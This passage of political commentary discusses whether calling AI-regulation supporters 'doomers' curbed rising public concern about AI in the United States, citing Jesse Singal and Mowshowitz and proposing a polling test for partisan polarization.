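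The label "doomer" did not stop public alarm about AI from growing in the United States. It may have slowed that growth, but we cannot tell without a comparable country where nobody used the word. The growing concern probably caused much of the name-calling, because opponents of regulation had more reason to attack its supporters once those supporters were winning. The rise in both concern and name-calling therefore does not show that the insult backfired.

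The word may also have become less damaging because it covers so many people. Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, called Yudkowsky the godfather of the "doomer" camp, but in the same article told readers that AI might kill them all and that there was no non-alarmist way to say so. When about two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, being called a doomer hurts a politician less than it did in 2023.

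Mowshowitz thinks the attacks were meant to create "negative polarization", in which people reject a view because they dislike those who hold it. If the attacks worked, the first sign would be a gap between the parties. Pollsters could check for this by repeating the September 2026 questions about extinction, on which Republicans and Democrats had agreed. But a gap that opened in 2027 might have another cause, since Democrats will control Congress by then and Republicans may turn against an AI bill simply because Democrats wrote it.
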